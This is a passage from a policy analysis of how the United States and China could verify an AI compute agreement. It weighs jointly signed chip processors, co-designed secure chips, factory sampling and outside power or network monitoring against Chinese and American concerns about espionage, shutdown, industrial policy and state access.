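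If Beijing rigged the Chinese processor to hide a 40-day run, the American signature would be missing. Washington therefore relies entirely on the American processor for what it knows about Guizhou. The Chinese processor gives Beijing some control over what the American one can do there and lets Beijing check data centres in the United States.

A Chinese government that feared spying would worry that the American processor could read a company's data and send it abroad. Engineers could reduce this risk by connecting that processor to the outside only through the Chinese processor, which would let through only the short signed statement. Even then, the American processor could leak a few bits at a time by varying the random part of its signatures, so China should ask for a type of signature that has only one valid form for each message. With these changes, fear of spying would be a weak reason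 to refuse verification.

Fear of being cut off is harder to address. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the device might lock if the two processors' reports don't match. A false report would then have to come from both processors, but either one could cause a shutdown. The United States could stop the Guizhou data centre by making its own processor give a conflicting report, and China could do the same to a data centre in Texas. After the ZTE ban, a Chinese official would have good reason to reject this design. The obvious concession is for a mismatch to trigger an inspection while the chips keep running.

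Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require a new firmware update every few months and block the AI chip without one. If both governments had to sign each update, either could halt the other's chips by withholding its signature. They could agree instead that the last jointly signed version stays valid until they sign another, but flaws in the old firmware would then take longer to fix. Petrie and colleagues also consider a list of tasks that no later rule could forbid. China might want that list to include running finished models, because hospitals and banks could depend on them.

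Industrial policy gives China much less reason to object. A Chinese firm would sell a processor for every AI chip under the agreement, including those in American data centres. Scher and Thiergart point out that a separate processor of this kind can be much slower than the AI chip, so Chinese companies that cannot yet match Nvidia could probably make it. Using two processors costs more. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which Chinese AI companies would dislike but could probably afford.

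Officials who wanted state access would object to the sealed enclosure only if it locked out the company that owned the data, since the police would get the data from that company.

### Checks that depend on one country's chips

US-made checks on US chips would be the quickest arrangement to set up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods, which could be ready in about a year, for checking where an exported chip is, who uses it and whether anyone uses it for something prohibited. Avellar and Grunewald think these methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

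China would have a strong security objection because American companies would control the circuit, the keys and the updates. Giving a Chinese body shared control of the keys and updates would address much of this objection, but not the fear of a backdoor in the circuit. China would also want an amnesty for its smuggled chips, because it could not declare them without admitting how it got them. An amnesty would require no concession from China, but the United States would have to forgive the evasion of its export controls.

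If China's motive is industrial policy, it would instead insist that domestic chips could qualify under the agreement too. An American check takes no sales away from Huawei, and it might even drive nervous buyers towards Huawei's chips. But if the agreement recognised only chips with the American check, every Chinese data centre would have to buy American chips.

Washington has its own reason to want checks that work on Chinese chips, because checks that work only on American chips would cover less of China's computing as Huawei's output grew. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne, though he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind.

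The second arrangement, in which each side uses its own root of trust, gives China nearly everything it has asked for since 2003. Any of the three motives would lead China to accept it, so its acceptance would not show which one mattered. The arrangement would also prove very little, because reports from Guizhou would be only as trustworthy as a Chinese manufacturer that depends on the Chinese state for its product certificate. Beijing would have the same problem with reports from Texas, so a Chinese government concerned about security would willingly host this arrangement but would not want to rely on it. It might be enough for an agreement that neither side had much reason to break, or it might serve as one layer of verification among several.

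### A chip designed together

No inspection can remove the suspicion that the designer planted a hidden weakness, but joint design addresses it. Engineers from both countries would have to justify each choice to each other, which Aarne and Petrie think would make such a weakness much harder to slip in. They consider a new design especially useful for the sealed enclosure, because physical protection is less developed than cryptography and mathematical proofs help less with it.

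The factory could still cheat. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each bloc there, send finished chips to randomly chosen testing sites and examine about one chip in a thousand in great detail. If a factory altered n chips and inspectors examined a fraction p of the total, the chance that they would examine at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, the chance is about 10% for 100 altered chips, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise any altered chip they examined. That is less certain given the lookalike circuits that Dorschel and colleagues found.

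Sampling is therefore better at catching a hidden training run than at catching espionage. A government that wanted to hide a large run would have to alter thousands of chips and would probably get caught. A spy who wanted to steal a model might need to alter only one, according to Aarne and Petrie, and would escape the sample 99.9% of the time. A Chinese official who mainly feared espionage should spend less effort bargaining over the sample size and more on limiting what any single chip could send out of the building.

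That official would also have to settle where to make the chips. China would distrust American-made chips in its data centres, and the United States would distrust reports from Chinese-made ones. The two governments could use factories in both countries, have both sides watch each factory, and mix the chips at random before delivery so that neither could choose which of its chips the other received.

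The offer would help China's industrial policy because Chinese engineers would learn from working on an advanced security chip, but an open design would produce no exclusive patents or licence fees. China would probably ask for a guaranteed share of production, which the mixed-factory plan would provide.

This arrangement differs most from the others on state access. Petrie and colleagues' processor can encrypt data so that only the intended recipient can read it, and the open design would leave the authorities no secret way to read it. A government that wanted such data would have to refuse the chip or insist on one that only signed reports. If China accepted the joint chip but demanded an extra copy of the keys protecting users' data, that would be strong evidence of a state-access motive, because an extra copy would not help Chinese chipmakers and would give foreign spies something new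 to steal.

Time is another obstacle. Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years, and that building the security into new AI chips and replacing the old stock would take two to five. Negotiating who designs what would take additional time.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

Outside monitoring doesn't depend on who made the AI chips, so it would work on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. If engineers build a power meter or network tap to receive signals but never transmit them to the chip, it can't send a shutdown command, so China would have much less reason to fear sabotage.

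China would still worry about espionage, and how much would depend on the device. A power meter reveals roughly how hard the chips are working. A network tap copies the data that passes between them, which may include parts of a company's model. China would probably accept the meter readily and bargain hard over the tap. It could ask for Chinese operators, a jointly built tap, and equipment that analyses the data on the spot and releases only a yes-or-no answer.

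But the devices that reveal the least are also the easiest to fool. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably recognise a prohibited training run from power use alone if a government was trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful if inspectors can look at the code for a limited time to learn what permitted work looks like on the meters. To stop those inspectors from passing on secrets, a host country could require them to live at the site and restrict their contact with home for a while. The secrets might be out of date in a few months or years anyway.

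Another of their ideas needs no access to the code. Operators would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow connections to everything else. The slow connections could carry a finished model's answers to its users, but not the much larger flow of data that separate groups must exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and make sure nobody changed them. This might suit a Chinese government that feared espionage, though it would heavily restrict any data centre used to train models within the limit.

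If the nuclear test ban is any guide, China would bargain over who could order an inspection as well as over the equipment.

Industrial policy and state access give China little reason to resist outside monitoring. Such monitoring doesn't affect the chip market, apart from a small trade in sensors, and the police can still go to the company for its data.

None of the five arrangements would find a data centre that China or the United States kept secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites and other methods could detect most undisguised sites with at least 10,000 Nvidia H100-equivalent chips, which together use about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and a government might succeed in hiding a larger one. They also estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have no known owner. Even a fully trustworthy root of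 trust would not help find those chips, whichever country made it.

### American objections to Chinese hardware

The United States would raise most of these objections if China asked it to install Chinese processors. American officials would ask the same questions that Chinese officials ask about Nvidia: who designed the circuit, who can sign its updates and whether the other country's intelligence services can give orders to the manufacturer.

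Washington would probably be harder to persuade of the two-root arrangement. American companies have the most capable models, so a leak from one of their data centres would do more damage than a leak from a Chinese one. Members of Congress who want to track every exported chip would have to let a Chinese component into America's most sensitive commercial sites. They might agree if the component had no outside connection and American engineers had examined it, the same conditions China should demand in Guizhou.

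An American refusal would be as hard to interpret as a Chinese one, because it could reflect fear of spying or a wish to protect Nvidia's market position. American negotiators who treated every Chinese demand for a domestic chip as protectionism would struggle to explain their own demand for an American one.

Reciprocal hardware would also not settle what the agreement should limit. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. If the threat covered chips, it might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also give China another reason to insist that the United States have no way to switch off the chips China already has.
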